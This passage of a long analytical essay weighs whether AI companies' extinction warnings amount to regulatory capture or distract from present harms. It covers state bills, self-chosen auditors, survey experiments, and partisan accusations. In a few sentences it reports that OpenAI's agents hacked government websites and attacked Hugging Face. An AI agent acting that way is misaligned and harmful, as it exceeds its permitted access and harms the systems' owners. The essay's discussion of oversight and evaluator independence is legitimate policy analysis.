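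Compliance is also only one barrier to entry. A developer that spends $1 billion to train a competitive model would spend only 1 percent more to meet the $10 million requirement in the example. The cost of computing power already keeps most people out of that business. The capture argument is more convincing for open-source developers and companies that adapt existing models, because their other costs are low enough for legal expenses to make a difference.

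### What the companies asked for

To establish that a company is using its warnings for regulatory capture, a critic needs to show that the company's proposals burden its rivals more than itself, and that the company makes them for that reason. The record can help test the first claim but contains only hints about the second.

OpenAI does not seem to have campaigned steadily for strict rules. While European legislators were working on the AI Act, the company asked officials not to treat general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as inherently "high-risk". About a week after his Senate testimony, Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, although he soon added that it had no plans to leave. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that when Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he stressed that ill-considered regulation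 should not slow AI in the United States.

SB 1047 would have required developers to test for catastrophic risks, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. It applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used an enormous amount of computing power, and to expensive adaptations of them. Because the threshold was based on training costs rather than revenue, the bill could have covered a new company with $300 million from investors and no customers. Critics said the bill would concentrate power in the largest companies. Open-source developers were particularly concerned about the shutdown requirement, since they cannot recall a model once others have downloaded it. Legislators narrowed that requirement before the final vote.

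Anthropic did not support the bill at first. It asked for changes, and legislators made several, including dropping a new state division for frontier models. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the improved bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said he was not certain, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). A company that wanted a powerful licensing office to keep out rivals would have had little reason to welcome the bill without that division.

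Amodei later explained that he had worried about rigid tests that would soon be out of date. In the same interview, quoted in KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, he said Anthropic did not want "to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition". The accusation of regulatory capture may have influenced what the company was willing to support.

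Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest models. He argued that smaller ones might be equally dangerous and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. Exempting small developers is the simplest answer to the charge of regulatory capture, but it leaves a gap in protection if a small developer can build something dangerous.

California's next attempt, SB 53, required less. The largest developers have to publish their safety protocols, and employees who report dangers are protected. Amodei wrote that the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. Anthropic publicly urged California to pass the bill. eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* reported penalties at that stage of $10,000 for minor violations and up to $10 million for repeated, knowing ones linked to catastrophic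 risk. Even the maximum would have been small for a company with billions in revenue.

The Decoder described Anthropic as the only major AI company that openly backed SB 53, and mentioned reports that OpenAI had tried to pressure the bill's supporters with legal threats. OpenAI's Chris Lehane also wrote to Newsom, warning against rules that might drive startups out of California. *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition* notes that his letter did not name the bill. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, called the letter misleading. The exemption supports his criticism, since few startups have $500 million in revenue.

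The table compares these positions. It includes New York's RAISE Act, a transparency law similar to SB 53, and the ten-year ban on state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025. The ban is relevant because opposing it kept state regulation possible.

| Law or proposal | Whom it binds | What developers wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's licensing plan, 2023 | Developers above a capability or computing threshold | OpenAI proposed it |
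| EU AI Act | Companies that offer general-purpose models, with more duties for the largest models, as well as high-risk uses of AI | OpenAI sought to weaken it |
| California SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Anthropic sought to weaken it, then gave cautious support; OpenAI opposed it |
| Federal ban on state AI laws, rejected 2025 | State governments | Anthropic opposed it |
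| California SB 53, passed 2025 | Frontier developers, with the main duties for those with over $500 million in revenue | Anthropic supported it and an exemption for smaller companies; OpenAI warned against state rules |
| New York RAISE Act, signed 2025 | Large frontier developers | Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the final version |

Ng's theory fits Altman's licensing plan better than anything else in the table, but OpenAI did not go on to support strict laws. Sacks's theory fits SB 53 badly, because the law mainly burdens Anthropic and its largest competitors and hardly burdens startups. The Senate also voted 99 to 1 against the ban on state laws, so anyone who blames Anthropic for the states' activity greatly overestimates one company's influence.

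Yandle's test still gives a reason for suspicion. Anthropic published its own safety protocol in 2023, so a law requiring one added little work for it and more for a competitor that had never written one. The mining companies that gained from the scrubber law had a similar advantage. But several other large developers had also published safety plans, so Anthropic's advantage over them was small. And a company that sincerely believed in publishing such plans would publish its own early and want the law to require others to do the same.

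Companies' behavior outside legislatures also matters, though much of it is harder to see. They talk to officials in private, and some of their executives and investors spend heavily on election campaigns. A bill that a company publicly supports may also be a milder alternative to one it fears more. Anthropic supported SB 53, a modest law aimed at large developers, but that does not show how it would respond to a law that stopped it from releasing a profitable model.

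### Capture through weak rules

Ng and Sacks object to rules that are too strict for small companies, but many researchers who study corporate influence worry more about rules that are too weak for large ones. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition of regulatory capture as the process by which special interests affect state intervention of any kind. By this definition, a company that uses its influence to weaken a bill also engages in capture.

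For the 2024 study *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in the United States. The experts mainly worried that companies' influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen of them mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems legislators discuss, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. The interviews record expert opinion and don't measure how much influence the companies have. But they suggest that a warning about extinction could serve a company even if it led to no new law, by influencing which problems get discussed.

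*Law Proofing the Future* explains that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes fast, a few companies hold most of the resources, and those companies know much more about their products than the officials who regulate them. Legislators who know they lack expertise ask for advice, and much of that expertise belongs to the companies the law would bind. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that this process "need not be a corrupt one". For example, an honest engineer who tells a senator which tests are practical may describe the tests her employer already runs.

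The same paper warns that groups other than AI companies might also capture a regulator. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies could lose income to AI, and could use a safety agency to protect their jobs. The rules might then be too strict for both large and small developers. Stigler's example of railroads using weight limits to hold back trucks is a better precedent for this danger than his example of refineries.

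More recent research looks at what companies do besides lobbying. Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argued in 2025 that developers use safety practices, including evaluations of their own models, to direct regulators toward voluntary standards that the industry controls. Their argument implies that even real safety work can have a political effect, because a company that can point to hundreds of pages of test results has a better case against being regulated, whether or not it ran the tests for that purpose. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines another channel, the public comments through which companies and others present evidence to regulators.

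### Auditors of the companies' own choosing

Critics raised a version of this worry in September 2026, after Amodei and Altman had promised to let outside evaluators into their companies. Conrad Stosz used to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that already tests some companies' models. He told the Associated Press, in a story published by the Los Angeles Times, that the companies were promising to set the terms of their own audits and pick their own evaluators, rather than asking for more oversight from CAISI.

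A company that chooses its auditor can choose a lenient one, or stop working with one that causes trouble. The auditor knows this and may become more guarded about what it reports. Rating agencies faced similar incentives before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities. AI evaluators also have no universal standard for testing the safety of an AI system, according to Andrew Strait, who recently left the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. Without a common standard, outsiders have trouble noticing that a test was too easy.

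Some proposals would give private auditors a legal role. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that the government authorize and supervise private bodies to certify developers who volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from some lawsuits over what their customers do with the models. SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, followed a similar plan. Competition between certifiers could produce better methods than a single slow agency would. It could also lead developers to choose the most lenient certifier, so the result depends on whether the government withdraws authorization from lax certifiers.

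OpenAI's representatives respond that the companies need independent auditors to check their progress if the government will not regulate. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Liz Bourgeois, said that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". Trump had rejected new rules, so in September a company that wanted outside supervision could not simply wait for Congress. This explains why the companies turned to private evaluators, but not why the companies should choose the evaluators themselves. They could have asked for more supervision from CAISI, or let a third party assign the evaluators.

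Evaluators who work with the companies can still publish findings that embarrass them. Stosz is now at Transluce, a laboratory that has tested systems with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. That September, Transluce revealed that OpenAI's agents had hacked American and Australian government websites. An evaluator that cared only about keeping its access would probably have stayed silent. Amodei said another independent organization, METR, could help check Anthropic's safety practices.

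Like Sacks, Daniel Kokotajlo suspects the companies of self-interest, though he also gives warnings about AI himself. Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and advised Coxon before his resignation, distrusts the companies' proposals because he thinks all the talk is a way to "dissipate and redirect" the public's desire for action. He fears that the companies' response to the warnings will produce too little regulation, rather than the excess that Sacks fears from Anthropic's warnings.

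Harrison Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst, described how a reputation for safety could keep competitors out without any law. If investors, chipmakers and cloud companies come to see the largest developers as the safest partners, smaller ones may struggle to get money and computing power. He called this "a wall or a moat". An exemption for startups would not remove this barrier, because private contracts would create it.

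Stosz wants to know whether evaluators inside the companies can investigate thoroughly without losing their independence and credibility. He chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, which is drafting best practices for the field, and said that even the forum is unclear about what the companies mean by "embedded evaluators". Much will depend on who pays the evaluators, who can dismiss them, and whether they may publish their findings without the company's permission.

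## The claim that warnings draw attention away from present harms

The *distraction argument* is that talk of existential risk draws attention and effort away from present harms such as biased decisions and surveillance. When senators spend a hearing on superintelligence, they do not spend it on how an AI company treats its workers or whose writing it used to train its models. The company could therefore gain from its warnings even if no legislature passed a law it wanted.

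People who make this argument often combine two claims. The first is that newspapers, funders and legislators spend less time on present harms because they spend some on extinction. The second is that companies talk about extinction in order to change the subject. Either can be true without the other. Hinton could be entirely sincere, and his warnings could still push a story about wrongful arrests off the front page. An executive could hope to change the subject and fail because frightened voters demand stricter rules on everything AI does.

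### What the critics said

The argument became prominent in spring 2023. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, objected in a statement, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded, published the statement on March 31.

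They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as marking synthetic media so that people can recognize it. But they thought talk of "powerful digital minds" overshadowed those proposals, and they said the letter left out the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and be accountable for what their systems produce. They also thought that describing AI as a mind misplaces the blame, because people who ask what the machine will decide to do may forget to ask who installed it. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

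Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, made a similar complaint that May, when Hinton left Google. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she compared the fear of AI to the ghost stories children scare each other with. She said this fear distracted people from the fact that a handful of corporations decide what AI does and whom it serves. She was also angry that Hinton had not supported Gebru and others when they lost their jobs at Google. He had just told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own, the kind of ranking the critics object to.

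In that interview Whittaker mostly described an effect of the warnings, but by June she was also suggesting that it was intended. *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized—it's worse than that* (Meyer, 2023) reported from a Berlin festival that she suspected an attempt to divert the world's attention from bias, disinformation and mass surveillance.

The journal *Nature* also argued that doomsday talk does harm, in an editorial published the same month and excerpted in AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. According to the editorial, such talk encourages nations to compete for an all-powerful machine, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation, presumably because no government wants to slow its own side down. It also lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation and leaves other communities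 out.

*Nature and the machines*, a reply to the editorial, accuses the journal of failing to consider the consequences of being wrong. If those who fear extinction are wrong, society wastes some money and starts late on other problems, but if people follow *Nature*'s advice and it is wrong, there may be no chance to correct the mistake. This is a good reason to study a danger whose probability is not negligible, but the critics think the probability of extinction is negligible. It also does not answer the distraction argument, because work on extinction could be worth doing and still take time from other problems.

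### The steps that need evidence

None of these critics set out step by step how the warnings lead to neglect, so Swoboda and colleagues tried to reconstruct the argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects, and its second is that these effects distract society from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether the warnings cause it, and whether it would distract anyone.

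| Supposed effect of the warnings | Does it happen because of them? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply | Not necessarily, since the money could also pay for work on present harms |
| Executives dominate policy debates and ask to regulate themselves | They are prominent, but so were tobacco and energy executives, who played risks down | It could |
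| Companies turn public discussion toward the future | There is limited evidence that they do so consistently | Somewhat, if they also play present harms down |
| Politicians write laws for future AI | President Biden's 2023 order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs; California's governor signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | It could in principle |

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. They are right that its proponents assert the causal steps rather than demonstrate them. But some of their own evidence is thin. To show that companies care about present harms, they mention that Google's chief executive called biased pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. One apology is weak evidence of what a company would rather discuss. One of the co-authors, Risto Uuk, also works at the Future of Life Institute,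 whose letter the critics were attacking.

The second premise is the weakest part of the argument because it assumes that the total amount of attention is fixed. Talk of extinction might get people who had never thought about AI interested in it, and some of them would then read about biased hiring software.

It is hard to tell from a simple trend whether warnings draw attention away from present harms. Suppose newspapers ran 100 stories a month about present harms before the warnings and 120 afterwards. The warnings could still have reduced coverage. If interest in AI was growing fast anyway, the papers might have run 150 stories without the warnings, in which case the warnings displaced 30. To test the distraction argument, a researcher needs to estimate what would have happened without the warnings, which an experiment can do.

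### An experiment on readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The participants were American, except for 1,500 British people in the second study. Each treatment group read five headlines with short introductions, about either existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. A control group read none. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of *The New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

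Reading headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. It did not lower their ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms. Those ratings rose by 0.18 points in the first study, and in the third the increase was too small to distinguish from chance. Participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

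The second study produced one contrary result. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three studies, and at the usual 5 percent threshold, three or four of that many tests would be expected to look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed significance (*P* = 0.051). The third study, with 4,800 people, found a rise of 0.11 points, which was far from significant. The published figures imply that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points would be hard to reconcile with the third study. Averaging the two estimates gives a fall of about 0.16 points, so if the headlines do distract readers from immediate harms, the effect is very small.

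The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias. They are less informative about priorities, because a person can rate every danger a nine out of ten, while a voter writing a single letter to her senator has to choose which danger to raise. Participants also read only five headlines, on one occasion, more than two years before the warnings of September 2026.

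### Newspapers, funders and parliaments

Some readers have drawn a much stronger conclusion from the result than Hoes did. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* says that Hoes "checked, and the claim simply is not true". The University of Zurich quoted Hoes as saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

Readers' concerns depend partly on what editors print. The participants who still worried about bias after reading about extinction had presumably learned about bias somewhere. If an editor has room for one AI story and chooses Jacob Coxon's resignation over an investigation of a welfare algorithm, readers don't become less concerned about welfare algorithms, but they never hear about that one. Foundations with fixed budgets and parliaments with limited time make similar choices. *Anthropomorphism in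 the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, accepts the experiments as evidence that the warnings don't distract individuals, but leaves open how they affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It discusses the experiments alongside an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

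The press still seemed interested in present harms in early 2025. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted news coverage from 27 countries into six categories of risk. Harms to society got the most coverage, followed by legal and rights-related risks. Existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental ones. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared news reports with academic papers and found that journalists put more weight on tangible harms, including misinformation, than researchers did.

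However, *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the share of articles with language about danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent after ChatGPT appeared. More articles also mentioned "AI risks" without saying which, so the increase could reflect concern about present harms, about imminent danger, or about neither in particular.

All of this predates Coxon's resignation. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) complained that words like "corruption" and "deregulation" were conspicuously absent from the coverage in the week or two after it. He thinks the press was missing the more serious story, that American regulators no longer function. He offers no count. A study could check his claim by following the same newspapers from August to October and comparing the number of stories on each subject with what earlier trends would predict.

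The funding data are easier to find but harder to interpret. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp 2025), a position paper from the Berlin organization AlgorithmWatch, reports that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. The Ford Foundation granted the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. The second grant, roughly four times as large per year, came after that spring's warnings.

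So at least some of the critics' organizations did not lose money when extinction became a popular subject. But foundations decide slowly, and two or three grants are a small sample. The $336 million is not conclusive either. Bristow and colleagues describe a widespread complaint that money and talent going to existential risk are diverted from work on social harms, and note that some people who work on existential risk dispute that there is an imbalance. Even a large imbalance would not prove diversion, because a donor who gives to AI safety might otherwise have bought malaria nets, in which case researchers who study bias have lost nothing.

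AI safety and AI ethics researchers do mostly work separately. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) mapped 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that more than 80 percent of collaborations stayed within one field or the other. This separation might make it more likely that warnings draw attention away from present harms, since the two groups compete for students and grants without knowing much about each other's work. But both fields could also grow at the same time for years, and co-authorship data cannot show whether the growth of one held back the other.

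At the international AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth dealt with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organizers said other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable, since climate summits also concentrate on warming rather than local habitat loss. A critic could answer that bias and surveillance also cross borders, as easily as software does.

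*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation. The committee did not rule out catastrophe. Its members had evidently heard the argument that such warnings distract from present harms and taken it as advice. Legislators who heed that argument are less likely to be distracted, which can make the argument less true.

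### Whether companies intend it

Nicolas Kayser-Bril, AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, makes the most direct accusation. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins in December 1953, when the heads of several cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York after scientists had linked smoking to disease. The executives decided to ask for more evidence rather than fight the findings directly, and "more research is needed" became the industry's answer for decades. Kayser-Bril thinks AI executives have found a new way to the same goal, which is to point to a much larger harm that their products might do later instead of casting doubt on the harm the products do now.

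He supports this mainly with a sequence of events. Government documents from 2016 and 2021 listed discrimination and other proven risks, but not the collapse of society. The letters followed in 2023. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction in a speech and moments later praised the voluntary rules that American AI companies had designed. She later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

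The sequence is suggestive, but ChatGPT was released between 2021 and 2023, and it would have given officials new worries whatever the executives said. Governments also have other reasons to weaken a law, such as fear of falling behind economically.

Kayser-Bril himself says that tobacco is a contrasting case. Cigarette makers played down the danger of their products, as did the nuclear industry, because alarm can lead to restrictions. A company that exaggerates the danger of AI to avoid a law on deepfakes might get a much stricter law instead. Swoboda and colleagues make this point too. Lawsuits also exposed internal documents that let historians show what the tobacco companies intended. Nobody has produced such documents for AI. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and pushed ahead than that they agreed on it in secret.

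Loi and colleagues think companies are comfortable with warnings of extinction because extinction would make profits irrelevant, while a law on discrimination would cost them money next year. But a scared government could also cost a company money by stopping it from training its next model.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that concern rose when the messages described nearby harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public action. Several of them work for campaign or policy groups, so they have a professional interest in what persuades people. If they are right, talk of extinction is a poor way to capture the public's attention, but it might suit a company that prefers the public worried and passive.

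The accusation came up again in September 2026, when Sarah Shoker, a former leader of OpenAI's geopolitics team now at the University of California, Berkeley, spoke to the Associated Press in a story carried by the Los Angeles Times. She said that focusing on potential threats puts Silicon Valley in a more comfortable position and moves the conversation away from the environmental effects of data centers, mass surveillance, hacking by AI systems and the use of AI in war. She said of military AI that "these systems are already used to kill people".

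Shoker has inside knowledge of the industry, but she was describing whom the conversation helps, not a plan she had seen. Hacking is an odd item on her list, because Amodei based his September essay partly on the attack on Hugging Face and so drew attention to something that had already happened. Her case is stronger on war, since the use of AI by armies was not among the three risks Amodei named in that essay, although Anthropic had argued openly with the Trump administration about military uses of its models earlier in the year.

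### Where the two concerns help each other and where they compete

Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Bristow and colleagues likewise find that the two camps support many of the same policies, and that both think technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously. Some measures do seem to serve both, at least partly:

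- **Audits.** An outside auditor with real access to a model can test whether it treats job applicants unfairly and whether it would help someone make a weapon. But these are different tests, done by different experts, and someone has to decide how to divide the hours.
- **Incident reporting.** A company that must report its systems' failures gives regulators early signs of both discrimination and disobedience. Much depends on the definition. If only events that endanger many lives count as incidents, a wrongly refused loan will never appear in the records.
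- **Liability.** A developer that has to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. This works best for present harms, where there is a victim who can sue and a company that can pay. Extinction would leave neither.

The two concerns compete more directly over technical work. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing bias and abuse from training data, which makes sense to someone worried about discrimination but might do nothing to stop a system from escaping control. An engineer who spends a year on that cannot spend the same year on ways to shut down a disobedient agent.

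People who warn of imminent AI danger also compete with those concerned about present harms for influence over legislators. Loi and colleagues note that in 2022 an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich, who became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. They do not show what the senator neglected as a result. But a Senate office has few people who understand AI, so it matters which problems they have studied.

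Loi and colleagues' deeper objection is to *longtermism*, the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. They think concern for present harms and concern for the far future could support each other in theory, but not once one side uses a method of calculation that always favors it. Suppose a foundation must choose between a project that will certainly save 10,000 lives and one that lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million. If it counts only the roughly 8 billion people alive now, the second project saves 8,000 lives on average, so the first is better. If it also counts 10 trillion people who might live in the future, the second saves about 10 million on average, and no realistic project for people alive today can compete. Loi and colleagues add that the one-in-a-million figure is somebody's judgment, not a measured frequency like how often a coin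 lands heads.

This is a strong objection to arguments that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous populations. It has less force against someone like Hubinger, who thinks the danger is high enough to deserve priority for the sake of people already alive. If critics think his estimate is far too high, they disagree with him about the probability, not about whether the warnings distract from present harms.

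The warnings may sometimes also add to present harms. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI technologists compare their systems to nuclear weapons but use talk of an arms race and "existential" risks to discard the strict safety thresholds that came with the nuclear age. An official who believes that a rival is about to build superintelligence may approve a targeting system whose error rate would once have disqualified it. This would put people living where the army uses the system in more danger.

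## Political motives alleged against those who warn and those who deny

In September 2026 the leaders of the Trump administration began calling the warnings a political maneuver. Critics on the left already traced them to an ideology about humanity's future. The people who deny the danger also have interests, and some of them spent tens of millions of dollars on that year's elections.

### Trump, Vance and Sacks

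Trump published his posts on September 14, two days after Amodei's essay. He called the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax and suggested that those who wanted guardrails had also warned about climate change, which he considers another hoax, according to Business Standard (2026). He also wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers and said only China was happy about it.

The L.A. Times reported that Trump blamed China for the conspiracy, but the post it quotes says only that China likes the result. China might well gain if the United States alone slowed down, but that would be true whether or not the danger is real. Chinese officials did not sound happy, though. On the same day, China's spy chief warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party's control of the country, and the foreign ministry criticized "fearmongering".

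In a clip posted by the journalist Aaron Rupar, Vice President JD Vance told reporters that morning that he felt "a little bit weird" about so many frontier AI companies "begging the government to regulate them", and that it seemed like "a bit of a trojan horse" (Rupar (2026)). IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* notes that he named no company and did not explain what he thought they would gain. He also said that AI had obvious risks and that he wanted to "regulate smartly". Vance therefore suspects the companies' motives without denying the danger, so his position differs somewhat from Trump's.

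David Sacks has been more specific about the alleged hidden motives. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that Sacks has attributed the alarm to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. After Coxon's resignation, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the reaction was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, connected with the election season and the growing threat from open-source AI. The timing is weak evidence for this, because the warnings came two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face as well as two months before an election.

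He also wrote on X that the companies needed nobody's permission to slow down, and that they should stop pretending antitrust law had to be suspended so that they could "form a cartel". Training new models is expensive, so if all the leading companies agreed to do it less often, each would save money without losing customers to a faster rival. Amodei's proposal that companies agree to limit the pace of progress could have this effect.

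Amodei's supporters can answer that a company slowing down alone would let a less careful competitor take the lead. Outsiders could partly judge an agreement's purpose by its terms. It would look like a safety measure if it limited dangerous capabilities but left newcomers free to catch up, and much more like a cartel if it also limited cheap, harmless models.

### Why an industry would ask for rules

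Trump also asked, in a post that Business Standard quotes, when business leaders had ever requested rules that would ruin them "if strongly implemented". He meant this as a criticism of the executives' business sense. But a suspicious reader can infer that the rules would not really ruin the companies and look for a hidden advantage, as Vance does, while a more trusting reader can infer that the executives must be very frightened to risk their businesses.

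A writer in The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, also asks why Anthropic would undermine confidence in its whole industry a few months before selling shares. He concludes that Coxon's resignation was an "op" to win control over regulators and eliminate competitors. But he thinks people should take the concerns seriously even if the motives behind them are bad.

Trump's condition "if strongly implemented" is important because a company can ask for strict rules while expecting legislators to pass weak ones, or none. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* objects that nobody seems willing to slow the race. OpenAI did pause training of its most advanced models later that month. The pause is better evidence of concern than a request for regulation, although it came after OpenAI's own agents had caused serious trouble.

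### Donors, fellowships and government posts

Many accusations from the right concern effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to find the ways of giving that do the most good. Some of its largest donors consider AI one of the gravest dangers to humanity. In September the Defense Department promised "Americanism, not effective altruism" in a graphic on X.

The Daily Wire relies on research by Parker Thayer, who looked at which accounts promoted Coxon's announcement within 15 minutes. Some belonged to officers of three groups that want limits on AI: Encode AI, the AI Policy Network and the AI Futures Project. Thayer found that Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype and one of Anthropic's leading investors, had made grants on the advice of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Tallinn had granted more than $2.5 million to the AI Futures Project since 2024, $516,000 to Encode in 2025,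 and $2 million to the AI Policy Institute, the AI Policy Network's sister organization. Thayer took these figures from the fund's own website.

The Daily Wire infers that Coxon coordinated his resignation with people who have a financial interest in Anthropic. Coxon told Fox News that he had not coordinated it with any third party. But Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had advised him beforehand. Their contact also explains why Kokotajlo reacted so fast, so there is no need to assume that a donor instructed him.

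It is also unsurprising that the three groups share a donor, because few people fund this kind of work. If Tallinn had funded half of all the groups that campaign for limits on AI, and three were chosen at random, there would be a one in eight chance that he had funded all three.

The theory also does not easily explain what Anthropic would gain. Coxon accused the company of gambling with people's lives, weeks before it published its prospectus, and said a temporary ban on improving AI models might be necessary. Such a ban would stop Anthropic as well as its competitors, and would probably reduce the value of Tallinn's investment.

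Some people with ties to effective altruism have worked in government. An Open Philanthropy fellowship placed a staff member with Senator Heinrich in 2022, and in 2024 the Biden administration put Paul Christiano, a researcher with longtime ties to the movement, in charge of AI safety at the new US AI Safety Institute. Critics infer that such people serve their funders' agenda. But people who worry about AI are likely to apply for both these grants and these jobs, so they would have the same careers even if nobody gave them orders. Proving control would require evidence such as instructions telling a fellow what to recommend, and a list of grants doesn't provide that.

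If a person's background were enough to prove hidden control, the argument would also apply to Sacks, who invests in technology companies and co-chairs the president's council on science and technology.

The warnings offered Democrats a political opportunity. The Daily Wire counted 22 governors and members of Congress who responded to Coxon's post by calling for AI regulation, 19 of them Democrats. Barack Obama told donors that month that AI should move to the center of the party's agenda before the 2028 presidential primary. But the concern was not confined to one party. John Thune, the Republican leader of the Senate, was working with Democrats on a bill to prevent AI's most catastrophic risks, including its use in making biological weapons.

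### The accusation from the left

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a very different accusation against many of the same people. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they argue that the pursuit of AGI grew out of seven related ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of the first four look forward to technology that transforms human beings or creates something greater. Rationalism here means a largely online community that tries to reason better and has worried about AI for many years.

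Gebru and Torres trace this bundle back to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. They point out that its members share ideas, institutions and donors, and that many of them hope AGI will bring about a future in which enhanced or digital beings spread through space. On this account, the people who promise paradise and the people who fear extinction both believe that AGI will decide humanity's fate. This belief attracts money to attempts to build systems that can do everything. Gebru and Torres consider such systems impossible to test properly because nobody can define what they are for. They want developers to build tools for well-defined tasks instead.

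The overlap between these movements is well documented. Nick Bostrom, whose work on superintelligence influenced many of the warnings, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. It is harder to show that the ideology explains why people warn. A parent can fear that AI will kill her children without holding any view about space colonies or people in the far future. The ideology's adherents include people who want to build AGI quickly and people who want to halt it, so it cannot explain why a particular person chose to warn.

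A complete history of these ideas could explain why certain donors give much more to prevent extinction than to fight biased software, but it could not establish whether people could keep control of a superintelligent system. The Daily Wire and Gebru and Torres can both document the money from this network of donors, but they disagree about whose politics it serves. The Daily Wire fears that the network will help the left control AI, while Gebru and Torres associate it with wealthy technologists and the legacy of eugenics.

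### What those who deny the danger could gain

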